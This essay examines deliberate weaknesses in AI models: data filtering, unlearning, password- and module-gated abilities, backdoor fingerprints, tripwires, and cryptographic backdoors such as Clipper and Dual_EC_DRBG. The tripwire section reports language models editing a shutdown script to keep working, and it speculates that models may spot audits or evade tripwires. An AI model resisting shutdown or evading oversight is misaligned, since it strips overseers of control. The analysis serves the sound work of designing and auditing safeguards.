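A developer who fears that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon can remove the relevant texts before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on language models with 6.9 billion weights. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a technical list, which removed about 8.4% of the pretraining text. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, they did no better than chance in one of two formats.

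Filtering matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can retrain them and nobody can recall the copies. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens about the removed subject. They also still lacked knowledge of the subject after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, another method, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, so a customer could remove that safeguard by accident.

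Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of a run of ten thousand steps at about $50, if the attacker already has suitable texts. They also trained models on protein sequences and left out all proteins from viruses. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predictions about viral proteins, but hardly affected their other predictions. Training on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of about $14 for a model with 650 million weights and $47 to $79 for one with 3 billion. If the cost keeps growing in proportion to size, it would be $5,000 to $8,000 for a model with 300 billion weights, which might deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group.

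A filtered model can also use information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the passage this way, and combining it with filtering resisted several attacks better than either method did alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

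Filters can be more precise than a list of forbidden terms. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine from the training data, as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead had a smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology. Filtering makes a model useless for legitimate questions about the removed subject as well as harmful ones, so the developer has to choose a subject that honest users can do without.

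Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. This avoids training a new one, but the removal is less durable. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities, because the method had mostly hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. More thorough methods can damage the rest of the model. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared methods for models that handle both images and text. Attackers recovered the least knowledge from the model treated with a method called IDK, succeeding about 9% of the time, but that model averaged only 35 on two general tests. The method that preserved the most general ability was much easier to reverse.

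### Abilities behind a credential

Knowledge of how to attack computers also helps the people who defend them, so a designer may want to give it to some users and withhold it from others. The easiest way is to train the model to refuse or do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Technically this is a backdoor, like the ones in the UK sandbagging contest. It is also weak protection. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on a few demonstrations restored the restricted abilities without the password. *Locket* (2025) points out that users can also guess or share a password.

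Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, build the lock into the model's structure. Each layer has a large core and a small module for every sensitive subject. Its output is

h_out = E₁(h) + Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h), summed over the modules i = 2 to N,

where h is the layer's input, E₁ the core and Eᵢ one of the modules. The switch mᵢ is 1 for users who may have the subject and 0 for everyone else. During training, a text on virology always changes the virology module but changes the shared core only some of the time, so the specialised knowledge collects mainly in the module.

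Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching modules off gave nearly the same results as training separate models on filtered data, and producing five versions took one training run instead of five. When half of the training texts had no subject label, the model did about as well on a switched-off subject as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. With filtering, the figure was 85%. Even at 60%, a model has learned a lot about the subject, so the term "switched off" can be misleading. The largest models they tested had 5 billion weights, and they don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

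A developer can delete the modules before publishing the weights, which leaves nothing to unlock. El Feghali and colleagues want to publish the locked part too and give a key to authorised users. Their key is a list of swaps that rearranges about 5% of the model's weights, and the rearranged model has abilities that the public one lacks. In a test on a model with 180 million weights, the rearranged version recited all 400 invented biographies it had learned, and the public version recited none. Training the public version on half of the biographies revealed nothing about the other half, and having 90% of the key was almost no help.

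The lock requires little extra computation. The 180-million-weight model needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary one to reach the same quality on public text, and occasionally training the second arrangement can add as little as 5% to the computation. But El Feghali and colleagues offer no proof of security, and their largest model had only 650 million weights. Training with the lock also left traces that partly reveal which weights the key moves, though not how it moves them.

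Several restrictions in one model can interfere with each other. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) gave different users different restrictions within one set of weights. The forbidden abilities generally stayed suppressed when restrictions were combined, but restrictions that were harmless separately could together damage the model's fluency and its other knowledge. A developer would therefore have to test the combinations that users will get.

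### Marks that prove ownership

A developer who fears theft can fine-tune a model to give an odd answer to a secret phrase. If a rival's service later gives the same answer, the developer has evidence that the rival copied the model. This too is a backdoor, and *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) recommends testing such marks against the methods researchers use to repair backdoors. Many marks would probably not survive, since *SEAL* (2025) reports that later fine-tuning often eliminates them.

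Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, designed attacks that bypassed all ten recent marking schemes they tested while keeping the models useful. The reported results for two newer schemes are much better. SEAL anchors the mark in knowledge the model already has, and about 99% of the mark's bits reportedly remained readable after attempts to remove it. *iSeal* (2025) claims that its mark always identified the model under attacks that reduced earlier schemes' identification rate to 0%. Both results come from the schemes' inventors and appeared two months after the attacks on the other ten, so outsiders still need to try as hard to break the newer schemes.

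The statistically undetectable backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, a secret list z that its owner can add to any input with almost no effect on the output, can also serve as a mark. To prove that he trained the model M, he shows z to a judge, who runs the model twice and checks that

‖M(z) − M(0)‖ ≤ δ,

where 0 is an input of all zeros and δ a very small number. The judge needs only black-box access. The real trainer always passes. Other people have practically no chance of finding a list that passes, even with all the weights, if the usual assumption about lattice problems is correct.

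The proof of origin and the backdoor are the same list of numbers, z. A trainer who can use z to convince the judge can also use it to make an image-matching system report a false match, and if he publishes z, anyone who reads it can do the same. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that he use a zero-knowledge proof instead of revealing z. He could then prove his ownership repeatedly, but he could still cause false matches. That hardly matters if the model sorts pictures of shoes, but if it compares faces at a border, the border agency would have to trust him never to use z for anything except proving ownership.

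Neither the backdoor nor the proof of origin extends to language models. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the proof of origin will still work after a thief has altered the weights.

### Stunting and tripwires

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "stunting" to mean limiting a system's mental abilities or the information it can reach, for instance by running it on slow hardware. The limits must be strict enough to make the system safe without making it useless. He also warned that a very capable system might infer a great deal from very little information. Filtering training data is a mild form of stunting, and it fails easily when a model gets the missing information another way, as happened with the models that answered from a supplied passage.

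"Tripwires" are tests that run while the system works and shut it down if they detect signs of danger. A tripwire could fire on an attempt to reach the internet or a sudden jump in ability. It doesn't limit the system's abilities until it fires, so its main drawback is false alarms. If a service handles a million requests a day and the tripwire wrongly fires on one in 10,000, it will stop the service 100 times a day, and the operator will be tempted to disable the tripwire.

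A system that detects a tripwire may avoid it, and a model that recognises audits, as Claude Mythos 5.2 often did, might also recognise bait. A model may also circumvent a stop signal. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave language models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models altered the shutdown script so that they could continue, in some cases even after being told to allow the shutdown. The setting was artificial, but the result is a good reason to put the stop mechanism where the model cannot edit it.

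A stop signal can also be hard to tell from sabotage. Suppose an army's own designers built the backdoor from Banerjee and Aarne's example into its drones, so that a marker stops them from attacking, and the army painted the marker on hospitals. The mechanism would be identical to a saboteur's, and an enemy who learned of the marker could paint it on tanks.

### Clipper, Dual_EC_DRBG and *Keys Under Doormats*

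Cryptographers have argued about deliberate weaknesses for decades, and their experience is the strongest case against building them in. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen with legal authorisation. Each chip had its own key, and two government offices would each hold half of that key. With each call, the chip sent a block of data from which the police could recover the call's key. The receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a 16-bit check.

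A 16-bit check has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour. The call was then encrypted as usual, but the police received a useless block. Criminals could therefore avoid the government's access, while honest users would still have depended on two offices to guard everybody's keys. The encryption method was classified, so outsiders could not check it freely. The government gave up the plan within a few years.

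Dual_EC_DRBG is a generator of random numbers that the US standards institute NIST published in 2006. Encryption programs need random numbers for their keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points that people can add together by a certain rule. From its secret state s, it calculates

output = x(sQ), with 16 bits removed, and next state = x(sP),

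where sQ means Q added to itself s times and x(·) takes the horizontal coordinate. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. From one output, he can try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing bits, recover the point sQ and multiply it by d. The result is sP, which gives him the next state and every later output. Without d, nobody knows an efficient way to do this.

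Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 led to reports that the National Security Agency had planted the weakness, and NIST withdrew its support the next year. The generator was public the whole time, but outsiders could not establish where Q came from or whether anyone knew d.

The worst consequence came to light in 2015, when Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Checkoway and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, found that an intruder had replaced the firewalls' Q in 2012. Whoever chose the new Q could have known the matching d and decrypted customers' traffic. The intruder only had to change one number in the existing generator, rather than design a new backdoor.

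*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) brought together the general argument against guaranteed access to encrypted messages, which American and British officials were again requesting. The paper raised three main objections. Guaranteed access would force companies to give up good practices, such as deleting keys after use. It would make systems more complicated and therefore more prone to faults. The stored keys would also attract thieves, because one theft could expose everyone. An entrance built for the police also works for anyone else who gets the key, and if the entrance is secret, the people it puts at risk don't know they should guard it.

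### When a built-in weakness can be defended

These objections are strongest when someone holds a secret that gives them power over other people's machines. Many limits involve no such secret. If a model was never trained on virology, no password can unlock that knowledge, and its developer knows no more about using the model than anyone else. Asimov's First Law, which everyone in the story knows about, is a limit of this kind.

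If a secret is unavoidable, the designer can divide it so that no single holder can use it. One method hides the key k in a random curve

f(x) = k + ax + bx²,

with the arithmetic done on a fixed, finite set of numbers. Each of five holders receives one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore k, while two points leave every value of k equally possible. The holders must also be independent of each other. Clipper divided its keys between NIST and an office of the Treasury, both of which belonged to the executive branch whose police wanted to listen. Dividing the key also stops protecting it once the holders assemble it on one computer, so they need to trust that computer as well.

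Operators who run a model on their own servers can log every use of a locked ability, let an outside body read the log, and withdraw a user's access. They can't do any of this when people have downloaded the weights and unlock the ability with a key. In both cases, publishing the weakness lets customers plan around it and researchers look for ways to break it, as Blaze did with the Clipper chip before many people depended on the chip.

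### Four questions for a designer

A designer who wants people to trust a machine because of its weakness should be able to answer four questions:

1. Do the people who rely on the machine, or whom it affects, know about the weakness?
2. Who can do something with it that they could not do with a machine that lacked it?
3. What happens if it breaks or its secret leaks, and can anyone repair it?
4. Can outsiders confirm that it does only what the designer claims?

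Dual_EC_DRBG fails all four, although its formula was public, because a published mechanism doesn't reveal who holds the key.

Filtering a subject out of the training data is a defensible way to build in a flaw, because the developer can announce what is missing and nobody gains a hidden ability. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, data and filtering code. Choosing the subject is still a form of power, since a government could benefit from keeping others ignorant of its crimes by having them filtered out. If an attacker restores the missing knowledge, the model is about as dangerous as an unfiltered one, which is tolerable only if the developer has kept its other safeguards. Outsiders who have the data can search it for the subject. Those who have only the weights can fine-tune a copy and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. If it returns after ten unrelated examples, it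 was already in the model, whereas a model that needs thousands of training steps on the subject probably had to learn it.

The rearranged weights of El Feghali and colleagues do worse, even if the developer announces the lock. Only people with the key can use the locked abilities. The key for the small model is about six kilobytes, and if it leaks, the developer can't change the lock on copies already downloaded. People without the key can't examine the locked version, which could contain a secret loyalty as well as the advertised knowledge of virology. Giving an auditor the key helps, but she can't be sure it is the only one, since El Feghali and colleagues have built a model with three keys.

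The same ability is easier to justify if it is in a removable module. The developer can delete the module from the published weights and offer the complete model only on its own servers, with a log of who uses it. An auditor with access to those servers can then test the model with each module on and off. The public has to trust the operator's control of the switch, but a leaked password would no longer unlock the ability in every copy.
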